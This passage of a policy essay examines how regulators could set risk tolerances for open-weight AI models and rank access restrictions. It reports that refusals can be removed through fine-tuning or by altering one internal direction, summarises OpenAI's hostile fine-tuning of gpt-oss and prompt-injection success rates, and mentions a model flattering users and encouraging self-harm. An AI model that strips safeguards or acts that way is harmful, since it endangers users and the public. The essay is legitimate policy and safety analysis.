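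A tolerance based on comparison with other models is also the easiest kind for an outsider to test, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the same tasks. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it compared the model with others on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. On that test, the release added almost nothing to what people could already download. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which suggests that the absolute level of capability was already high.

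Such comparisons are less common than the consensus suggests. Tse and colleagues write that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against these baselines. Casper and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that it is unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones.

How much risk a release appears to add depends on what the regulator compares it with. Tse and colleagues set precautions by comparing an open model with the best closed models. One that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation, and one well below them gets a lighter check. This is a sensible way to direct scarce testing effort, but it would be a poor measure of marginal risk. Classifiers, monitoring and possible bans keep an attacker from using all of a closed model's capability. An open model somewhat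 weaker than the best closed model, but stronger than anything else available for download, could therefore still add a lot of risk.

The baseline also varies by domain. A new model might be no better at biology than models people can already download but much better at hacking, and a regulator that compared only overall scores would miss the added hacking risk.

### Ten small steps

The harder objection to using marginal risk as the standard is that each release raises the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk.

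Suppose a society decides that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe must not exceed 1%. To apply this limit to individual models, its regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the existing risk. The risk starts at 0.2%, and ten developers each publish a model that adds 0.15 points.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Adds 0.2 points or less? | Total 1% or less? |
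|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.20% | 0.35% | Yes | Yes |
| 2nd | 0.35% | 0.50% | Yes | Yes |
| 5th | 0.80% | 0.95% | Yes | Yes |
| 6th | 0.95% | 1.10% | Yes | No |
| 10th | 1.55% | 1.70% | Yes | No |

All ten releases pass, and the society ends up with 1.7 times the risk it said it would accept. This isn't double counting. Each increment is what the release added to everything already available, so the increments sum to the whole change. If every release may add up to d, then n releases may add up to n × d, and enough of them will break any absolute limit. (Better defences could bring the total back down in the meantime, but the marginal test doesn't check whether they have.)

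One solution is to freeze the baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold does this by measuring the help a model gives relative to the tools available in 2021. If the regulator in the example always compared with the starting risk of 0.2%, the second release would fail, because it would bring the total increase to 0.3 points. But with a frozen baseline, the regulator would also have to block an eleventh model that merely matched the tenth, even though it would add no risk. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this by letting the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company promises to confirm first that the risk landscape has changed, and to check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

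Another solution is to cap the total risk and keep the marginal test for individual releases. The sixth developer would then be refused permission to release a model no more dangerous than the first developer's. This is unfair, although fisheries regulators do much the same when a season's quota runs out. In the first section, a developer could always comply by withholding the model. If residual risk means the total risk in society, that stops being true once the total passes 1%, because withholding the seventh model does not reduce the risk from the first six. The statute would therefore have to let developers release models that add no risk even when the total is above the cap.

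Even then, the rule would depend on how small an increase tests can detect. If they can't detect an increase smaller than 0.05 points, twenty releases that appear to add nothing could together add nearly a whole point. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends have changed what the threshold should be. A regulator is better placed to do this review, since no single developer is responsible for the total.

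### How far open models trail closed ones

The gap between open and closed models determines how long a restriction can delay access to a capability. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months, citing research from 2024 and 2025. More recent estimates are shorter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts it at about 4 months. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, found a gap of 4 to 7 months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covered only cyber tasks.

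Suppose a developer decides not to publish a model that would have added 0.15 points to the yearly risk, and a competitor publishes an equivalent one four months later. The decision has avoided a third of a year at the higher risk, or about 0.05 points. That delay may be worthwhile, particularly if software companies use the closed model during those months to find and patch flaws. But a regulator that ignored the competitor would greatly overstate the benefit, because it would credit the decision with avoiding the full 0.15 points every year from then on.

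These estimates are limited measures of risk. A general figure like Epoch's doesn't show the lag in biology, and the institute's figure covers only cyber. Both compare models that the public can use, although developers often have stronger ones in-house. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of a company's models if it trains with them in mind. And a lag in months doesn't measure how much the risk differs between two models. Four months might separate two models that are equally useless to an attacker, or a model that can't complete an attack from one that can. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) cites a joint US–UK government analysis that rated the offensive cyber capabilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind. That is consistent with a lag of a few months if capabilities are improving quickly.

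### Users who go elsewhere

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that if a government restricts open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services or providers outside Western regulation. The restriction, he says, then moves the risk to places where nobody can see it. He expects a monitored cloud service with subsidised access to keep more of the activity in view, though some people would still leave to avoid oversight.

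His evidence comes from related cases. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months before the Department of Justice broke up the network. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Software such as Ollama lets people run compressed models on home computers, where no provider can monitor them.

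This shows that people evade restrictions on AI, but not how much harm follows. An office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot to summarise a contract is very different from someone planning an attack. Neither the smuggling case nor the survey measures what happens when would-be attackers lose access to one model and look for another. Some will find an equally good substitute, and others will settle for a worse one or give up. Gomes claims only that restrictions "may" displace risks. His preferred remedy, safeguards built into the chips that run the models, would take years to cover the hardware already in use.

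Still, displacement matters to the procedure because it means a stricter measure isn't always safer. In the hacking-model table, "no release" had a risk of 0. But suppose withholding the model would send its users to an unmonitored download, creating a risk of 6. With a tolerance of 5, withholding would then fail the protection duty while the open API passed. A regulator defending a ban would have to estimate where users would go, and a challenger relying on displacement would have to show that the relevant users would actually switch to the alternative.

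### China's draft export controls

Chinese companies supply many of the strongest downloadable models, so the baseline depends heavily on Chinese government policy. Webster pointed out in August 2026 that the government could stop companies from publishing weights. Since it had let them release DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, he concluded that officials considered the risk acceptable. He thought a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests might change their minds.

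On 16 October, two ministries proposed to require export licences for the core technology of the largest and best Chinese models. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the three alternative tests. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if

1. training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer),
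2. the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
3. it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities.

None of these tests measures risk, and only the first two set a definite threshold for companies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the first as of 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of the computing needed to reach it. Four models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. The third test could cover almost any prominent model, because the ranking can be for overall performance, training efficiency or the number of user requests, and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

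The proposal would leave the existing baseline in place because it exempts technology that is already public, such as the weights of Kimi K3. Its effect on future releases is less clear. According to Akin, open-source technology may qualify for "automatic authorization", in which case Chinese companies could keep publishing and the baseline would keep rising. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) warns companies not to treat this easing as already in force. Exporters already have to register exports in advance, and the firm lists licensing model weights for use abroad among the activities that require registration. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV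 Technologies* (2026) still described the licensing rules as a proposal.

The draft rule could raise the baseline before slowing its growth. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rule is final, and to keep later models just under 2 trillion parameters. That limit would constrain some companies. Alibaba, for example, announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a signal from Beijing that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

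If Beijing refused licences, the marginal risk of other countries' releases would grow. An American company's next open-weight model might add little risk if an equally capable Chinese model were about to appear. Without the Chinese model, the same release would be the most capable model available for download, and a regulator could justify restricting it on evidence that would otherwise have been insufficient. Users abroad could still reach the Chinese models through an API, which the draft does not restrict. A regulator would then need one baseline for what people can do through a monitored service and a lower one for what they can do with weights on their own machines.

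## How can access restrictions be ranked from least to most restrictive?

To find the least restrictive safeguard that meets the tolerance, a regulator has to rank the options. The table in the first section ranks four of them from 0 to 3. A longer list includes pairs that can't be ranked without deciding whose loss matters more.

### Earlier gradients of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, from most to least restrictive: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, API access, downloadable access and fully open. Under Shevlane's "structured access", developers offer capabilities through interfaces they can monitor and revoke. A paper by Seger and co-authors recommended staged or gated release for the most capable models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes three ways to characterise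 openness: a gradient, a numerical score, and a simple division into open and closed.

These gradients rank access by what a developer shares, but a least-restrictive-measure requirement needs a ranking by what users lose, and the two can differ. Solaiman places downloadable access closer to the open end than API access. But if a developer closed a public API and let fifty universities download the model instead, it would move towards openness on her gradient while cutting off almost all its users.

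Toh and Jain sort access by the user's purpose instead. Anyone could download a model meant for learning and use it anonymously, researchers and businesses would register for stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the strongest. This is closer to what a least-restrictive-measure requirement needs, but it still ranks access on a single scale. The upper part of the middle tier allows either gated downloads or hosted access, which exclude very different people.

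### Nine options

The table lists the options in a rough conventional order, from most open to most closed.

| Option | Who loses access | Uses lost | For how long | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full open-weight release | Nobody by rule, but many people lack the hardware | None by rule | Not applicable | No, because copies spread |
| Open weights after filtering hazardous training data | Nobody by rule | Legitimate work in the filtered field, such as some vaccine research | The life of that model | It can publish an unfiltered model later, but can't recall the filtered one |
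| Delayed open-weight release | Everyone except early testers | All uses during the delay | Usually weeks or months | Yes before release, no afterwards |
| Download for vetted institutions | Individuals, and organisations that fail or can't afford vetting | All uses, for those left out | Until the developer widens the list | It can add institutions, but can't be sure of recovering copies |
| Open API with classifiers | Almost nobody, apart from people offline or in unserved countries | Offline use, inspection of weights, and harmless requests that the classifier blocks | As long as the weights stay private | Yes |
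| API for verified users | People who can't or won't prove who they are | As for the open API, plus anonymous use | Until the developer drops the checks | Yes |
| One capability blocked | Nobody loses the whole model | The blocked task, including its defensive uses | Until the developer unblocks it | Yes, if the weights are private |
| Vetted partners only | Nearly everyone | Everything outside the partners' agreed work | Until the developer widens access | Yes, if the weights are private |
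| No release | Everyone outside the company | All | Until the developer releases the model | Yes |

Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 moved through several of these rows in two weeks. The company announced on 14 August 2026 that it would withhold the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also planned to reserve the model's most sensitive exploit features for vetted partners. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

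Even then, not everyone could use them. The model needs at least 217 GB to run, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which rules out ordinary laptops. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI*, the licence also requires some companies that sell access to hosted models to pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue exceeds a set amount. The model spread despite these limits. Its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

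Downloads for vetted institutions are less familiar in AI, but biomedical researchers have shared data this way for years. Özcan and colleagues point to dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which give sensitive health data only to trusted researchers who meet security standards. They also suggest a "sandbox", in which researchers experiment with a model but never hold the raw weights. Both arrangements need continuing money and staff, which a small developer may not have.

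The best-known case of access for vetted partners only is Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders with access to it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. People who couldn't use the model may still have benefited if the software on their computers became safer. A count of people without access may therefore overstate how much the public lost from this restriction.

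### Six dimensions of restriction

One way to rank restrictions is by how many people they exclude, and an open API excludes few. Another is by how deeply they let people use the model. Asking it questions is the shallowest use, fine-tuning it is deeper, and examining its internals is deeper still. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that a hosted fine-tuning service provides most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor users and cut them off. The company sells such a service, so it has an interest in the claim, but it also concedes that some work requires the weights. Researchers discovered that they could remove a model's refusals by altering a single direction in its internal activity only because they could study open weights directly.

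Privacy is a third dimension. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to an outside server can run a downloaded model on its own machines, an advantage of open weights that Tse and colleagues also stress. Identity checks also reduce privacy, even for people who pass them. A journalist or dissident might prefer a weaker model they can use without being identified.

Cost can reverse the usual order. For a student with an old laptop, a cheap API is less restrictive than published weights that need 217 GB. The student may be able to buy access to the published model from another company that hosts it, but would then depend on that company's prices and privacy rules.

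A restriction's duration also matters, and it's hard to weigh against the number of people excluded. A two-week delay for a million users takes away two million user-weeks of access. Permanently excluding 20,000 people takes away as much after a hundred weeks, and more after that. But the delay might come in the two weeks when defenders most need the model.

The last dimension is dependence on the developer. An API customer can lose access if the developer raises its prices, tightens its filters or goes out of business. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in, and nobody could withdraw the model once Hugging Face had a copy. That permanence makes publishing weights risky, but it is also valuable to users who fear losing access.

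### Why some pairs have no order

One measure is clearly less restrictive than another if it is at least as good for users on every dimension and better on at least one. To write this down, give each measure m six scores, r₁(m) to r₆(m), where a higher score means more restriction. Then m is less restrictive than m′ if

rᵢ(m) ≤ rᵢ(m′) for every i, and rᵢ(m) < rᵢ(m′) for at least one i.

This is a partial order because it ranks some pairs of restrictions and leaves others unranked. It replaces the single rank R(m) from the first section.

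The rule settles quite a few comparisons. Publishing weights today is less restrictive than publishing the same weights in three months. An API that anyone can use is less restrictive than the same API with identity checks. That order no longer holds if the developer relaxes its classifiers for verified users, as a security researcher might want. Not releasing the model at all is more restrictive than any useful form of access.

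But the rule can't rank a delayed release against a filtered one. With a delay, everyone waits and then gets the whole model. Filtering gives most people everything they need immediately, but a vaccine researcher may never get the part of the model she needs for her work.

A regulator could get a single ranking by adding up each safeguard's six scores, but it would first have to decide how much each dimension counts, which is the value judgement it was trying to avoid. Toh and Jain assign models to tiers without using weights. They rate a model on four axes, including capability and autonomy, and use the highest tier that any axis indicates. A regulator could likewise judge each safeguard by its most restrictive dimension. But a safeguard with one severe drawback would then rank no better than one with five, and safeguards that are severe in different ways would still tie.

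### An invented example

Suppose a regulator will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that people use a particular model to cause a catastrophe. This number and those below are invented.

| Option | Yearly risk, in chances per 1,000 | Within the tolerance of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 4 | No |
| Filtered weights | 1.5 | No |
| Vetted download | 0.9 | Yes |
| Open API with classifiers | 0.6 | Yes |
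| Vetted API | 0.2 | Yes |

Three options meet the tolerance, but the vetted API is ruled out because it restricts access more than necessary. It uses the same classifiers as the open API but serves fewer people.

The remaining two options can't be ranked against each other. Under the vetted download, say, 90 institutions get full control of the model, so they can run it offline, retrain it and study its internals, but everyone else gets nothing. Under the open API, everyone can use the model within the limits of its classifiers, but nobody outside the company gets the weights.

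Offering both an open API and downloads to all 90 institutions would exceed the tolerance if the two risks add, because the total would be 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. Combining the open API with fewer downloads could stay within it. If each institution that downloads the model adds 0.01 to the risk, an open API plus n downloads has a risk of 0.6 + 0.01n, which is within the tolerance as long as n is 40 or less.

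This package of an open API plus 40 downloads gives everyone what the open API alone would, and gives 40 institutions much more. The open API alone is therefore more restrictive than necessary to stay within the risk tolerance, and a strict reading of the requirement would rule it out. But the package still can't be ranked against the original vetted download, because 50 institutions would have only the API instead of the weights. The regulator has to decide how to divide the tolerated risk between the public and the institutions.

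### Ways to break ties

Thinking Machines says that developers should "choose the most open option the evidence supports". This resembles a restraint duty, but it doesn't establish whether the open API or the vetted download is more open, so a statute would need a further rule to rank them.

The legislature could write an order of preference into the law. If it put broad public use ahead of depth of use, the open API plus 40 downloads would count as less restrictive than the 90 downloads. If it put depth first, the 90 downloads would count as less restrictive. Either way, developers could predict the result before they spent money on a release. However, the list could go out of date. Solaiman's six levels don't list hosted fine-tuning separately, so a statute that copied them in 2023 would now have no clear place for it. Toh and Jain would have an independent body publish the criteria and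 access conditions for each tier, and such a body could revise an order of preference faster than a legislature could.

Another approach is to weight each option by the number of users it affects. Suppose the 90 institutions employ 10,000 researchers who would use the model, and the open API would attract 5 million people. If one researcher's full control is worth w times one person's limited use, the vetted download is worth more than the open API only if w is greater than 500. People who disagree about the ranking can at least see that they disagree about w. But a regulator has no obvious way to measure w, and the result would change if the regulator also counted people who benefit indirectly, such as everyone whose software the researchers make safer. Counting users also tends to favour the open API, so the needs of small groups, such as speakers of a minority language who want to retrain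 the model, would usually be outweighed.

A statute could instead give priority to research and defence. Thinking Machines proposes early API access for defenders, fine-tuning for vetted defenders and access to the internals for vetted safety researchers. In the example, this priority would favour the vetted download if the research needs the weights. Otherwise, an API with looser classifiers for verified researchers might be enough. Somebody would have to decide in advance who counts as a defender, but a company like Hugging Face may not know it needs a model for defence until hackers are inside its servers, when it's too late to apply. Such rules would probably favour large, established institutions.

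The simplest rule is to let the developer choose when several options pass the test but can't be ranked against each other. This is close to WTO practice, where a government that loses a case may adopt any replacement that complies. It spares regulators a judgement they may be badly placed to make. But a company that earns its money from API subscriptions will nearly always choose the API. Researchers who need weights would then rarely get them in these cases, even though no legislature had decided that their needs matter less.

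One reason to accept the API at first is that the developer can add downloads later, whereas it can't be sure of getting 90 copies back once they have been downloaded. A tie-breaking rule could therefore allow the API for a fixed period, then require the developer to reconsider downloads based on what it has learned about misuse. Without a deadline, the developer could keep putting off that review.

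The developer should also be free to choose between options only when neither is clearly less restrictive than the other. In the example, the company couldn't choose the open API alone, because adding 40 downloads would restrict access less and still keep the risk within the tolerance. It could choose between the API with 40 downloads and the option with 90 downloads. This rule would protect some research access without making the regulator decide how much a researcher's use is worth, but it would also oblige the company to give its weights to 40 outside institutions.

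## Can an open-weight release meet the tolerance?

An open-weight release can meet the tolerance only if the model stays within it after other people modify it. The developer of a hosted model can count its classifiers, monitoring and power to close accounts as safeguards, but once it publishes the weights, it can count only protections that are hard to remove from the model itself. Nobody has yet shown that such protections work well enough for models near the frontier.

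### What the developer can no longer do

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this rollback with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI published four months later. Downloads came to exceed 3 million a month, and OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can't add protections after release or revoke anyone's access. A developer also can't force an update, so a flaw remains in every copy whose owner doesn't replace it.

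Filters that a developer supplies with an open model are separate programs that users can switch off. Refusals are part of the model, but other people can train them away. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel count hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards. CBS News reports that a search of Hugging Face for models modified in this way finds more than 8,000.

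Some open models refuse very little to begin with. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses), and the model refused none of them. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark.

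Mark MacCarthy, writing for Tech Policy Press, argues that developers should install safeguards even if others can remove them. This makes sense for ordinary users. A company that runs an open model as a customer-service agent has no reason to remove the safeguards, and it needs the model to resist hackers who hide instructions in the text the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that such attacks compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, against 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Better safeguards would make the open model safer for that company, but they wouldn't stop someone who wants to misuse it.

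For deliberate misuse, then, the residual risk of a release is the risk from the most dangerous version that attackers can make. Let w be the published model and A the set of modifications they can afford, including leaving it as it is. Then

ρ(open) = max over a in A of ρ(a(w)).

Refusals reduce the risk of w itself, but they don't reduce this maximum if attackers can cheaply remove them. A also tends to grow over time, as people find cheaper ways to retrain models and better tools to connect them to. The developer of an open model can't tighten the safeguards in response, so it has to be confident before release that the maximum will stay at or below T for as long as people use the model.

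### Safeguards meant to survive release

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to retrain for harmful purposes. The researchers who develop these methods often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one update to the weights. When other teams attack the same kinds of defences, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's claim of tamper resistance until someone else has tried to break the defence.

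Another approach is to remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier methods rarely lasted more than a few dozen. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

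In *Open Technical Problems*, Casper and his co-authors accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. His statement in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training, is therefore too strong as a general claim. The paper also points out that the filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or paper that contained the answer, so a model with a search tool might recover some of what the filter removed. Casper and his co-authors knew of no test of how much this helps a large model with complicated real-world tasks.

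Later work supports filtering, though only in small models. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a test case, both filtering it from the training data and actively suppressing it during training. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with both methods needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical text as one trained with filtering alone. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Rathi and Radford of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance in the removed field more in larger models.

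A weaker filter failed in a much larger model. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A regulator therefore can't assume a filter works because the developer used one. More thorough filtering might still work in a model of that size, since halving a dataset leaves plenty to learn from.

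The effect of filtering training data also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole scientific field can build durable safeguards, but that filtering out a niche topic, or a tendency such as toxicity, does not. They consider the question open for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

The successful tests all used models much smaller than current frontier models. Kimi K3 has over 2 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Rathi and Radford's result suggests that larger models might benefit more from filtering, but they might also need more thorough filtering because they can learn from fewer examples. Filtering is therefore promising for frontier-scale models, but their developers have no reliable figure for how much it reduces the risk.

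Resistance measured in steps also has to be converted into the cost of an attack. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Suppose an attack costs $50 on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. If the cost rises in proportion to size, the attack would cost about $14,500 on a model with 2 trillion. If suppression during training raised that twentyfold, the cost would be about $290,000. This would stop most amateurs but not a well-funded group, so whether the safeguard is good enough depends on which attackers pose the most risk. Attackers also need suitable training data, which may be a bigger obstacle than money, but it's unclear how hard that data is to get.

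### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before release, a developer can also try to estimate the maximum directly by making the most dangerous version of the model it can. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI for gpt-oss-120b, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

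They first trained the model to stop refusing, which cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero with little loss of ability. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it access to a web browser, and in hacking, using competition exercises. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and a version of OpenAI's closed o3 without refusals.

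The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. On four further tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. It did worse than o3 at hacking. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold in both fields, and took the results as a reason to publish the weights. The researchers accept that the release might add slightly to the biological capability people could already download. Even that may be an overestimate, because they didn't give the other open models the same hostile training.

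METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method but didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured gpt-oss against a changing baseline, under its own framework and without external oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations.

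According to Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), gpt-oss had no tamper-resistant safeguards, so OpenAI's case for release depended on the model being too weak to reach the High threshold even after hostile training. That argument works only for models below the threshold, so OpenAI couldn't have used it to publish the weights of its hosted ChatGPT Agent, which it was already treating as High in biology.

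The result is weak evidence about the strongest open models of late 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A developer can reuse OpenAI's method but would have to repeat the experiment on each new model, using the best tools attackers have at the time.

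### Most developers haven't run the tests

Few developers do anything like this. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most existing evaluations suit closed models and miss the risks that come with open weights. In their review for RAND, an American research institute, they propose "proportional evaluation" approaches to fill the gap. They use four of these, PE1 to PE4, as criteria to assess 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

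*Open Technical Problems*, by Casper (also an author of the RAND review) and colleagues, describes how hard it is to test tampering well. Safeguards that survive one kind of modification can fail against another, and small changes to an attack can alter the result. Most research has looked only at fine-tuning, although people can modify models in other ways. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

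If the law requires developers to show that they meet the tolerance, a developer without such tests will usually be unable to do so. It may know how the model behaves as released, but it has no estimate of the maximum, which is what the protection duty concerns. The model may still be harmless, so a regulator that treats every missing test as proof of danger would block many weak models along with the dangerous ones and breach its own restraint duty. But the regulator also can't leave the tests until after publication.

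One answer is to require less evidence for weaker models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) discusses how regulators could choose the less burdensome of two equally effective tests. To make this possible, researchers must publish how informative their tests are and how much they cost, and determine the minimum a test must reveal to be useful. A small translation model might need only a quick check that it contains no dangerous knowledge and is too weak to learn much. A model that can write working exploits would need the full hostile training.

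For the most capable models, even thorough testing may not show that a release meets the tolerance. Zhang notes that Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, despite extensive evaluation. A company in that position could still host the model and monitor it for misuse, but publishing the weights would be much harder to justify.

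### The dispute over open weights

Nvidia and Microsoft led the July 2026 industry letter, according to Fortune (2026). In the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the signatories acknowledge the risks that weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that openness is itself a safeguard, since outsiders can find flaws and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that restrictions would weaken competition and leave everyone dependent on a few closed models.

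Hugging Face's use of open models to investigate its break-in supports the point about defenders, but the letter includes no estimate of whether defenders gain more than attackers do. Outsiders may find a flaw in an open model sooner, but fixing it in a new version doesn't change the old copies.

Dario Amodei accepts much of what the signatories say about cost. He disputes their claims about safeguards. In his reply, which Anthropic published, he gives the example of biology, where attackers might quickly weaponise a virus while a defence takes years to build. He also thinks that stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models would be useless against misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would rather restrict chip exports, stop companies from copying closed models on an industrial scale by training on their answers, and require safety tests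 for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. (Anthropic sells access to closed models, but Amodei denies that he wants to protect it from competition.)

Amodei proposes using tests to determine whether an open model adds risk. This fits a least-restrictive-measure requirement well, except that he doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputes the risk itself. It calls the idea that open models are inherently dangerous misguided, and sees a greater danger to innovation and liberty if the government favours closed ones. As evidence that open models are worth having, it cites a January 2026 study that put them above 90% of closed models' performance. That makes restriction more costly, but it also makes misuse more dangerous, and Cato doesn't discuss what happens when people strip out safeguards. (It also names Claude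 as the attacker in the Hugging Face case, when the agents were OpenAI's.)

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, comes closer to the requirement. It would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that "cannot be mitigated through less costly means". The essay concedes that open models are easier to misuse, but it disputes the strength of the evidence for catastrophic risk and stresses safeguards outside the model, such as screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. It claimed in August 2025 that the best models gave bad actors only negligible help, but GLM-5.3's exploits make that claim hard to maintain for hacking.

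On the other side, Özcan and colleagues would set stricter conditions for more advanced models and might limit some weights to verified users. They accept that openness has large benefits but doubt that current safeguards are good enough. MacCarthy would outlaw open models that fail a safety assessment. He accepts the drawbacks of that restriction for dangerous models. He also argues, against a common objection, that a ban can be enforced, because American law can reach hosting sites and cloud companies. Such enforcement would keep most businesses away from a banned model but would do less to stop an attacker who had already saved a copy. MacCarthy concedes that only international cooperation can solve the problem of users abroad.

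*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, suggests a bargain for AI companies that want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would promise to release capable open-weight models on a schedule, with each model first passing an independent risk evaluation. The paper acknowledges the risk of release but concludes that leaving the open market to China would do too much harm. The bargain would create something like a restraint duty on developers, though only for companies that accept it.

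### When withholding the weights is the least restrictive option

CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that most of the studies it examined that fine-tuned models or looked at their internals needed the weights. A regulator could justify withholding weights from such researchers under the requirement if

1. the most dangerous version that attackers could make from the weights would exceed the tolerance,
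2. no filtered or otherwise weakened version would be safe enough to publish,
3. the hosted model would stay within the tolerance, even allowing for the chance that someone steals the weights, and
4. attackers couldn't get much the same capability from another model.

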